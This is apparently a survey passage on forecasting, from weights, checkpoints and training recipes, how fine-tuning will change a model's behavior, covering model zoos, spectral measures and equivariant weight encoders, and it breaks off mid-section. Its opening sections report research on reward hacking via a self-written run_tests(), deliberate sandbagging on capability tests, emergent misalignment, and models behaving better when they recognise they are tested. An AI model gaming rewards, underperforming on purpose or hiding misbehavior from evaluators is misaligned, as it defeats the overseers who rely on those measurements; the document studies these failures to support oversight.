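# Predicting how further training will change a model's behavior from its weights and checkpoints

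## What is to be predicted, and from what

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts those weights. Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests, write better code or do one customer's job. Each further round changes the model's behavior, sometimes including behavior nobody meant to change. Predicting the effect of further training means stating what the trained model will do before the run has finished or, better, before it has begun. Researchers have tried to do this using the weights, copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints), the training data and records of earlier runs.

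### Weights, gradients and training runs

A network multiplies its input by some of its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this through many layers. The intermediate values are its activations. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities.

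Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction, many times over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of a step. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of $\theta_t$ saved to disk. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 examples of code in batches of 128, which took 43 steps, and saved a checkpoint every five steps.

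Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with finished answers, and the loss is high when the model gives those answers a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several attempts at each prompt, and a program or another model scores them. In GRPO, a common variant, the update favors attempts that scored above the average for their prompt. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 16 attempts per programming problem by default. The model therefore produces its own training examples. Training can reward only the kinds of attempt that the model produces, and a rare kind that scores well will be more common in the next batch.

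Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many fine-tuning runs train a LoRA adapter instead. The original weights stay frozen, and next to a weight matrix $W$ the run trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The adapter is also useful for research because it isolates everything the run changed.

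### Three failures worth predicting

Reward hacking is earning a high training reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed instead of doing the task. Deng and colleagues built an example from 992 programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will check the solution, but does not show its code. A model can therefore write its own run_tests() that accepts any solution, and the training environment will run it. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earns 3 more, so a wrong solution with a fake run_tests() scores 3.5, the same as a correct one.

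Sandbagging is performing below one's ability on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that notice, and in its written reasoning it mentioned the need to underperform. Researchers can also train models to sandbag. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), they trained models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, which lets them show that the models have the ability. Sandbagging matters because companies use measurements of dangerous abilities to decide when stricter safeguards apply. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds the worry that a model might hold back on safety work itself, for example by leaving hard-to-find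 vulnerabilities out of a security review.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it in models fine-tuned on answers containing insecure code, which gave toxic and harmful replies to unrelated questions. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as teaching material. In an example from Schreiber and Goldstein, two fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person. The copy fine-tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship," while the copy fine-tuned on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun."

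Researchers dispute how common this is. The original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen after the fact; on 48 questions fixed beforehand, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tried showed it with both random seeds, and those two had more than 200 billion weights each. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced it, using bad financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed at first to reverse the effect, but most of that rapid improvement disappeared once the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones. The effect looks real, but it is inconsistent and sensitive to superficial features of the data, so whether it will happen in a given run needs to be predicted and can't be assumed either way.

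### What the outcome of a run depends on

The outcome of any training run can be written as

$$\theta_T = A(\theta_0, D, h, \xi)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, $D$ the data (with their order, if someone has fixed it), $h$ the method and settings, and $\xi$ everything left to chance. The first three arguments after $A$ make up the training recipe. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, list what belongs to chance: which examples land in which batch, random alterations of the examples, and small irregularities in how the hardware does arithmetic. With LoRA the random starting values of the adapter join the list, and with reinforcement learning so do the attempts the model happens to write.

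Behavior is a function of the weights, $b(\theta_T)$, such as the share of harmful answers to a fixed set of questions. A share is a better choice than a single answer because the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from token choice, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

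The weights determine present behavior, up to this sampling noise, but future behavior also depends on the $D$, $h$ and $\xi$ of the further training. The question "Will this model turn deceptive if someone trains it further?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify that training.

Experiments bear this out for each argument. On the data, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the starting model does not settle everything, because fine-tuning it on different narrow datasets does not produce nearly identical scores on every question. The starting model still carries some information, since its activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, accounted for 20–50% of the variation in later scores. On the settings, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 0.03 times the usual value, which removed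 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Chance also matters, as three of their 12 open models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other.

Kwok and colleagues isolated the instability by training two copies of an image classifier with identical randomness, after slightly changing one copy. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach distinctly different solutions. Pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable, though in some language models more pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable. Behavior can still vary noticeably between fine-tuning runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between reruns of one recipe about twice as much as the usual error bar from sampling would suggest. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*,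 Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprising variance in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

A forecast should therefore predict a probability distribution conditional on a recipe, $P(b(\theta_T) \mid \theta_0, D, h)$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over final weights that is shaped by the data. Even a perfect forecast would have some spread, and one target run is weak evidence for or against a forecast because it shows only a single draw.

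Fixing $\xi$ as well determines $A$ completely, and running the training is a sure way to find its value. A forecast is useful only if it takes less compute, comes earlier or is safer than running the training.

### Three prediction tasks

Studies that "predict behavior from weights" do at least three different things, and they differ in what the predictor may use.

| Task | What it predicts | What it may use | What is off limits |
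|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the present model | $b(\theta)$ for weights that already exist | those weights, the activations they produce, labeled examples of other models | direct measurements of the property in question |
| Extrapolating a run in progress | $b(\theta_T)$, from step $t$ | checkpoints and logs up to step $t$, the rest of the recipe, reference runs | anything from after step $t$ |
| Forecasting a run not yet started | $b(\theta_T)$, from step 0 | the starting model, the data, the settings, reference runs | any update, checkpoint or log from the target run |

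Reading is studied mainly in weight-space learning, which is machine learning that uses the weights of other networks as its data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty peculiar to this field, which is that many different lists of weights compute exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but leaves every output the same, so a predictor has to give the same answer for both lists. Success at reading also provides little information about the future. A detector that identifies a misaligned model from its finished weights doesn't help someone decide whether to start the training run that would produce it.

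Extrapolation can draw on more evidence, but a smooth curve can mislead. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of the copy trained on secure code up to step 8 of 40. By then, the model had acquired 93% of the skill it was being trained for. Alignment then fell sharply, which extending the flat line from step 8 would not have predicted.

For runs that have not started, the rules of Deng and colleagues are a good example to follow. Their predictor may use samples that the starting model writes before training and complete records of reference runs that use less compute, but nothing from the target run. They also found that the rate of hacking before training does not by itself determine when hacking takes over. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set up a version of the problem for supervised fine-tuning. The forecaster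 receives a definition of the failure with sample test questions, a preview of the dataset, and a description of the target model that includes how often it already fails. It then returns the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure meaningfully more frequent.

### Why warn before training

Chen and colleagues object that if an overseer (such as a company's safety team or a regulator) waits to audit the finished model, any misalignment will already be present. The usual fix is more safety training against whatever the audit found, which is slow, may overfit the model to the audit's tests, and might even train it to hide the problem.

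OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives some support to that last fear. OpenAI worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research to train its model o3 against covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and when the researchers removed such recognition from models' written reasoning, covert behavior rose. A model that has stopped misbehaving looks the same from the outside as one that has become better at hiding it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the general problem that models able to detect a test may underperform on it or act safer than they are.

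A forecast from the training recipe has an advantage over an audit because it does not depend on how the finished model behaves under examination. The advantage is partial, since forecasters often use samples from the starting model, which might itself be sandbagging. A forecast can also only estimate how a model that does not yet exist will probably behave, whereas an audit examines the model itself. Chen and colleagues offer their forecast as a complement to audits, which seems right.

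### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts the percentage of misaligned answers after each of five invented fine-tuning runs. It also gives the probability that a run will "fail", meaning that the percentage will exceed 12.

| Run | Predicted % | Actual % | Probability of failure | Failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | no |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | no |
| C | 15 | 10 | 0.6 | no |
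| D | 10 | 15 | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0.9 | yes |

R-squared compares the forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average. The errors here are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 points, so their squares sum to 100. The actual values average 10, and guessing 10 every time gives a sum of 250. R-squared is therefore $1 - 100/250 = 0.6$. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who does worse than always guessing the average scores below zero.

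Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the values and measures only how closely the predicted order of the runs matches the actual order. The forecaster swapped A with B and C with D, which gives 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every predicted percentage were doubled, the rank correlation would still be 0.8, but R-squared would drop to −2.8. The order may be enough for choosing the safest of several recipes, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe.

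The probabilities have a similar pair of measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run received a higher probability than a randomly chosen sound one. Two failed runs and three sound ones make six pairs, and the forecaster has five of them the right way round (D is below C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting failure as 1 and no failure as 0:

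$$\frac{0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01}{5} = 0.156$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Halving all the forecaster's probabilities would not change the AUROC, but it would worsen the Brier score to 0.209, because the probabilities would then be too low for the runs that failed.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, can overstate a forecaster's skill. Only about 22% of cases in Chen and colleagues' test set were failures, so a forecaster that never predicted failure would be right about 78% of the time, yet its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

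## Predicting a network's accuracy from its weights

Accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly, is about the simplest behavior to predict from weights, because it is a single number that anyone with the test examples can check. Researchers train thousands of small networks, record the accuracy of each, and fit a predictor that estimates a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on any images. Of the three tasks above, this is reading the present model. Forecasting a model's later behavior from its weights is a separate task, but it can only work if a predictor can extract information about behavior from weights.

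### The Small CNN Zoo

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) built a model zoo, a collection of trained networks with their settings and results on record. Every network has the same design. Three convolutional layers each slide 16 small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and a final ordinary layer turns the result into scores for ten classes. Each network has 4,970 weights, which was tiny even in 2020.

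The team used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They converted the color images to grayscale so that the same network design would work for all four. For each dataset they drew 30,000 random combinations of training settings, including the learning rate, the rule for turning gradients into updates, the spread of the random starting weights and the share of the training images used. They trained one network per combination for 86 passes through the data. After discarding a few runs with numerical errors, they had almost 120,000 networks.

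Many of these networks have low accuracy. The best reached 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, and on three of the datasets the most common result was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The team deliberately kept the failures so that they could study networks under general conditions and not only successful ones.

They then tried several ways of presenting a network to the predictor. One was the full list of weights. Another, which worked better, was seven summary statistics: the mean, variance, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. They computed these separately for the filters and the biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) in each of the four layers, giving 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

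Three kinds of regressor turned these inputs into a predicted accuracy: a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, a neural network, and gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Half of each collection served for fitting and half for a single final test. With the 56 statistics on CIFAR-10, the linear model reached an R-squared of 0.727, the neural network 0.980 and the boosted trees 0.984. The boosted trees gave these results across the datasets:

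| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| 7 statistics of the whole weight list | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 56 statistics, layer by layer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

The 56 statistics predicted accuracy better than the 4,970 weights they were computed from. The team's explanation is that finding a quartile requires sorting, which the regressors probably can't do themselves, and that a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer examples. The 170 weights of the final layer alone did almost as well as all 4,970, scoring 0.969 on CIFAR-10.

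The team also took predictors fitted to networks trained on one dataset and applied them to networks trained on another. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because accuracies are much higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the predictors still ranked the networks partly correctly. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Tau was 0.85 to 0.93 within one dataset, and between datasets it ranged from 0.60 (fitted on SVHN, applied to MNIST) to 0.80 (fitted on MNIST, applied to CIFAR-10). Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

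Changing the architecture worsened the predictions more. The predictor was tested on a published set of 216 ResNets in three widths. These are much larger image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers. Only the statistics of the final layer have the same format in both kinds of network, so the predictor used just those 14 numbers. The tau between its predictions and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. These results are clearly better than chance, but a tau of 0.28 means that more than a third of the pairs are in the wrong order.

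### Measures from the spectrum of a weight matrix

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, trained nothing at all. They downloaded hundreds of published models and compared quantities computed from the weight matrices with the test accuracies that others had reported. For an $N \times M$ weight matrix $W$, they form

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^T W$$

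and compute its $M$ eigenvalues $\lambda$, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. They then fit a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$, to the upper part of the histogram of eigenvalues. A small exponent $\alpha$ means that the histogram has a long tail of large eigenvalues. According to their theory, such a tail appears when a layer has captured correlations in the data at many scales, so a smaller $\alpha$ should go with a better model. Their main measure averages over the $L$ layers:

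$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l} \alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}$$

The exponent describes the shape of the spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ describes its scale.

Within a family of image classifiers, a straight line from $\hat{\alpha}$ to reported accuracy fit well, with an R-squared of 0.92 for six VGG models, 0.96 for five ResNets, 0.98 for four DenseNets and 0.89 for a larger set of 19 ResNets. But the first three fits used only four to six models each, which is few for fitting a line, and the models in such a family differ mostly in depth. The deepest is usually the most accurate, so almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would fit well.

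GPT and GPT2-small, two early OpenAI language models, have the same number of layers, but according to the paper, GPT had a deficient training set. GPT is the weaker model, yet it has the better (lower) $\hat{\alpha}$, 7.01 against 9.62 for GPT2-small. Some of GPT's layers have abnormally small largest eigenvalues, which lower the average. The problem is visible in the exponents alone, since GPT has many unusually large ones. Martin and colleagues therefore use the plain exponents to detect badly trained models and advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

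### The generalization gap

A network can label every training image correctly and still do badly on new ones. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 100% on its training images and 85% on the test images has a gap of 15 points. The Small CNN Zoo is of little use for studying this gap because its networks are too small to overfit, so their training and test accuracies are nearly equal.

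One way to predict the gap is to use the margins of the training examples. An example's margin is its distance from the nearest point at which the network would change its answer, measured in the input or in the activations of any layer. Unterthiner and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Yiding Jiang and others estimated these distances in the hidden layers of large image classifiers and used them to fit a linear model that predicts the gap. The method requires running the training set through the network, and the distances have no exact formula, so the estimates take a lot of computation and may be inaccurate.

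In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), Jiang, Foret and colleagues invited researchers to submit measures that predict generalization. Entrants received trained classifiers and their training data, but no test data, and had to rank the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that all the networks within a task had about the same training accuracy. Ranking them by gap therefore amounted to ranking them by test accuracy, and a measure could not score better by detecting how well a network fit its training data.

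The scoring addressed another shortcut. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) gives the metric as conditional mutual information,

$$I(\mu;\, g \mid h_S)$$

where $\mu$ is the submitted measure, $g$ the true gap and $h_S$ a set of training settings. It is the amount that $\mu$ adds to one's knowledge of $g$ when one already knows those settings. A measure that merely separated deep networks from shallow ones would earn nothing once depth was among them.

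None of the three winning teams relied on weights alone. As described in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022), one team measured how consistently the network's activations group images of the same class, another tested how well its answers held up when the training images were altered, and the third built a graph from its activations. Measures derived from theoretical bounds on the generalization gap didn't win, which Ballester and colleagues take as a sign that such bounds are far from practical use. Their own method computes how closely the activations of each pair of neurons correlate, links neurons at gradually looser thresholds, and records when clusters and loops appear and vanish. On two of the contest's tasks, simple averages of those records predicted the gap about as well as the winning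 entries did.

*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained an image generator on the training data, produced artificial test images and measured accuracy on those. This beat the top three teams by a large margin on the tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like classifiers. The result suggests that few methods will predict accuracy better than running the network on plausible inputs, when that is possible. *Input margins can predict generalization too* objects that such a method, however practical, does not connect generalization to any characteristic of the model. That may not matter to an overseer who only wants an accuracy estimate.

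### Many weight lists for one function

Any method that takes raw weights as input runs into the neuron-swapping problem mentioned earlier. Take a network with one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\sigma(2x) + 4\cdot\sigma(-x) - 3\cdot\sigma(5x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The incoming weights are (2, −1, 5) and the outgoing weights are (1, 4, −3). Swapping the first two neurons gives (−1, 2, 5) and (4, 1, −3). This only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every $x$. Three neurons can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, so six different weight lists compute this function. In the Small CNN Zoo, each of the three hidden layers has 16 filters, so every network has $(16!)^3$, or about $10^{40}$, equivalent lists. A predictor that treats position in the list as meaningful would have to learn all these equivalences from examples.

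Summary statistics avoid the problem because a mean or a quartile doesn't depend on order, but they also discard too much information. Randomly shuffling the filter weights within each layer, without rearranging the next layer to match, would leave all 56 statistics unchanged. The predictor would then give the scrambled network the same accuracy as the original, though the scrambled network would almost certainly perform at chance. The high R-squared values therefore hold only for weights that ordinary training produces. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge this by restricting the prediction problem to such weights.

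Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, designed a network that keeps the individual weights and still respects the symmetry. Its layers are equivariant, which means that reordering the neurons of the input network reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. A final step sums or averages over neurons, and after it the order no longer matters at all. For the weight $w_{jk}$, which leads from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, the simplest version of such a layer computes

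$$h_{jk} = d\,w_{jk} + b_1\,\mathrm{in}_k + b_2\,\mathrm{out}_k + c_1\,\mathrm{in}_j + c_2\,\mathrm{out}_j + \sum_s a_s T_s$$

Here $\mathrm{in}_k$ and $\mathrm{out}_k$ are the sums (or averages) of all weights entering and leaving neuron $k$, and likewise for $j$, while $T_s$ is the sum (or average) of all weights in matrix $s$. Each output combines the weight itself, totals for the two neurons it connects, and a total for every matrix in the network. The layer learns the coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. They are the same for every neuron in a given layer of the input network, so their number depends on that network's depth but not its width. This version treats the network's inputs as interchangeable with one another, and likewise its outputs, which usually isn't true. Another version drops that assumption but takes more computation.

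On the Small CNN Zoo, the more compute-intensive version reached a Kendall tau of 0.934 for CIFAR-10 and 0.931 for SVHN, compared with 0.915 and 0.843 for a predictor using the layer statistics. The share of network pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 4.3% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.9% to 3.5% on SVHN. So the individual weights contain some information about accuracy that the layer statistics don't, though not much on CIFAR-10.

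Respecting the symmetry matters far more for recovering what a particular network computes than for predicting its accuracy, which is easier because accuracy is reflected in coarse features of the weights. Zhou and colleagues also used small networks that each store a single image, returning the color at any given coordinates, and tried to predict from the weights which digit or object the image showed. For MNIST digits, an ordinary neural network that read the weights as a plain list was right 14.5% of the time. Adding randomly reordered copies to its training data raised this to 21.0%, while the equivariant network reached 92.9%.

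Graph networks are more flexible. In the versions that Han and colleagues survey, each neuron becomes a node carrying its bias, and each weight becomes a link between two nodes. The encoder repeatedly updates every node from its links and neighbors. Because it adds up the neighbors' contributions, their order doesn't affect the result, and the encoder can accept networks of different shapes without a specially designed layer for each. Some versions also handle scaling, where multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by the same positive number can leave the network's function unchanged.

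Another option, called probing, is to describe a network by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs instead of by its weights. Two networks that compute the same function then get the same description, even if their weights differ. The inputs don't have to be real images, and some methods learn which inputs are most revealing. Probing also works when an overseer can query a model but can't obtain its weights. But it is similar to ordinary testing, and the description covers only the behavior that the chosen inputs bring out.

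### Compressed codes of weights

The methods so far fit a predictor to one labeled property. A hyper-representation is instead a general-purpose code that a network learns from weights without labels. An encoder compresses the list of weights into this code, a short vector $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the weights from it. Training penalizes the squared difference between the original and reconstructed weights. A second penalty pushes together the codes of altered copies of the same network, such as those with reordered neurons or added noise, and pushes apart the codes of different networks.

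Early hyper-representations took in the whole weight list at once, which limited them to small networks of one fixed design. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, removed that limit with SANE. It first reorders each network's neurons to match a reference network as closely as possible. It then cuts the weight matrices into slices of equal length and labels each slice with its layer and position. The encoder, which is built like a language model, processes a window of consecutive slices at a time and returns a code for each. The average of all the codes describes the whole network. A ResNet-18, with about 12 million weights, becomes a sequence of some 50,000 slices. (The decoder can also produce weights for new networks, which is a subject of the next section.)

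To find out what the codes contain, the team fitted linear predictors to them for three properties: test accuracy, the number of passes through the data so far, and the generalization gap. They did the same with the layer statistics. The R-squared values for networks trained on three datasets were:

| Property | MNIST: statistics | MNIST: SANE | SVHN: statistics | SVHN: SANE | CIFAR-10: statistics | CIFAR-10: SANE |
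|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| Passes so far | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.771 |
| Generalization gap | 0.393 | 0.402 | 0.711 | 0.760 | 0.909 | 0.772 |

The learned codes, then, predict about as well as the simple statistics and sometimes clearly worse. The same holds for ResNet-18s trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where the R-squared for accuracy was 0.795 with SANE and 0.802 with statistics. Both predict much better than the raw weights. A linear predictor given all the weights of the CIFAR-10 networks had an R-squared of −7.58, far worse than always guessing the average. SANE's advantage over the statistics is that it can turn its codes back into weights.

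### Generalization or traces of the training recipe

A predictor could score well on all these tests by estimating the training settings from the weights and then the accuracy from the settings, without detecting anything about how a network generalizes. Training settings affect both the accuracy and the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 networks by the range of their biases in the first and last layers. Most of those trained with plain gradient descent fell along one line, while those trained with two more elaborate update rules formed separate groups and were much more accurate. Han and colleagues also cite work that recovered training settings from the weights.

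In the Small CNN Zoo's control experiment, the training settings alone predicted accuracy with an R-squared of 0.918 to 0.935. Because this prediction uses nothing from the trained network, it could be made before training starts. No single setting was enough (the learning rate alone gave at most 0.035), so the prediction depended on their combination. The 56 weight statistics still did considerably better. On CIFAR-10, they left 1.6% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, compared with 6.6% for the settings. The team raises the possibility that some of this improvement only means that accuracy is easier to compute from weights than from settings.

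Part of the signal is probably just whether the network learned anything. All biases in the zoo started at zero. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the two better update rules, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network in the group near chance and above 0.1 in every other network. A rule that checks whether training has moved the biases can therefore separate failures from successes, and it scores well on a collection with so many failures. But it may not help pick the better of two good networks.

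The transfer to ResNets suggests another shortcut, which is that the predictor tracks training accuracy rather than test accuracy. Its rankings agreed better with training accuracy at every width. The difference was small except in the widest networks, where tau was 0.50 for training accuracy and 0.32 for test accuracy. The two accuracies were almost the same in the zoo used for fitting, so fitting did not push the predictor to distinguish them.

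Networks that differ only in their random seed can also leak information between the fitting and test sets. In the 2019 margin study, three networks shared each combination of settings, and the split could separate them. Gaps varied about a hundredth as much among networks that differed only in seed as they did across the whole collection. A predictor could therefore have done well by recognizing a test network's settings and reusing the gap of a network it had been fitted on. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by training only one network per combination. As a result, their zoo can't show whether a predictor can distinguish two networks that have the same settings but different seeds, and those differences are the only thing the weights could reveal beyond the settings.

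In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) split their measure $\hat{\alpha}$ into its scale and shape parts and found what amounts to a Simpson's paradox among the competition's networks, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. For example, if deep networks had small norms and high accuracy while shallow ones had large norms and low accuracy, small norms would predict high accuracy overall, even if networks with smaller norms were less accurate than others of the same depth. Somewhat similarly, the scale measures did well on the pooled networks but could do poorly at a fixed depth when other settings varied. The shape measures did well at each depth but could fail when depths were mixed.

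When Ballester and colleagues plotted their topological summaries against the gap, the networks also fell into neat clusters by depth. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth attribute the correlation between SANE codes and accuracy in published models partly to the tendency of models with more layers to be better. In their ResNet-18 tests, the confounder is more likely to be training time. Han and colleagues list the random seed as the only setting that varies in the standard ResNet-18 zoo, so much of the spread in accuracy presumably comes from mixing checkpoints from early and late in training. SANE predicted the number of training passes there with an R-squared of at least 0.98, and knowing how long a network has trained is enough to predict roughly how accurate it is.

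A network's weights contain information about its accuracy beyond what the training recipe provides, but it is unclear how much, and the headline R-squared overstates the amount. The most convincing tests hold the recipe or the training accuracy fixed, as the competition tried to do. Such tests are rare, and all the ones covered here use image classifiers.

### Larger networks and transformers

*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) presents a zoo with more deliberate variety. Its networks differ in width, which changes capacity relative to the amount of data, and in batch size or learning rate, which changes how noisy training is. Earlier research had found that networks fall into five "phases" along these two dimensions, including underfitted, overfitted and well-generalizing ones, with abrupt changes between them. The zoo's 12 collections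 contain about 2,500 networks, including 264 small GPT-2-type language models, and more than 60,000 checkpoints. The networks have 11,000 to 900 million weights each.

In a pilot test, a linear predictor on layer statistics estimated the test accuracy of unseen ResNet-18s with an R-squared of 0.92 for SVHN, 0.90 for Tiny ImageNet, 0.89 for CIFAR-100 and only 0.54 for CIFAR-10. It estimated the generalization gap with an R-squared between 0.53 and 0.67. These values are well below the 0.98 or more reached on the Small CNN Zoo, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since a linear predictor reached only 0.727 there on CIFAR-10. The zoo also has three seeds per combination of settings, so models that differ only in seed need to be kept on the same side of the split.

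In the same study, the team took ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them all in the same way on STL-10, another set of photographs. Networks from the well-trained phase adapted better than underfitted or overfitted ones. The region of settings that gave the best fine-tuned networks shifted when the starting networks were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a less closely related dataset, instead. The state of the starting model therefore carries some information about a later run, but what it implies depends on the new data. The team compared regions of settings and identified the phases by measuring loss on the training data, so the result doesn't show that weights alone could predict the outcome.

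Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder, partly because their symmetries go beyond reordering. In a basic attention layer, where tokens exchange information, the network multiplies the output of one weight matrix by that of another, and rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged. Any angle works, so infinitely many weight lists compute the same function. Zhou and colleagues said their 2023 design could not handle ResNets, transformers or very large networks. A later generalization, which Han and colleagues describe, derives equivariant layers for transformers too, so the remaining obstacle is largely scale.

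According to the survey by Han and colleagues, researchers have validated these methods mostly on small and medium-sized networks, and attempts with transformers typically use only part of the weights or undertrained checkpoints. Han and colleagues think that processing all the weights of a large model directly takes too much computation and is hard to generalize. They also note a lack of standard benchmarks. Training data is limited too. The one transformer zoo they list has 10 pretrained image models and 240 fine-tuned versions, whereas Unterthiner's predictors learned from about 15,000 networks for each dataset, and training that many frontier language models is not feasible. They suggest exploiting the repetition of similar blocks within a transformer, compressing the weights before encoding them, or working only with the small modules that fine-tuning adds, such as LoRA adapters.

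## Hypernetworks that output trained weights directly

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes in a description of a task, a dataset or an architecture and returns weights in one pass, without gradient descent on the new task. If these weights matched those that a proposed fine-tuning run would produce, an overseer could test them for bad behavior before deciding whether to start the run. How closely they match depends first of all on how the hypernetwork was trained.

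### Two training objectives

Let $c$ be the description, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, and $H_\phi(c)$ the change to those weights that a hypernetwork with weights $\phi$ outputs. Task-loss training applies the generated change, measures the loss on the task's own examples $D_c$, and passes the gradient back through the generated weights to $\phi$:

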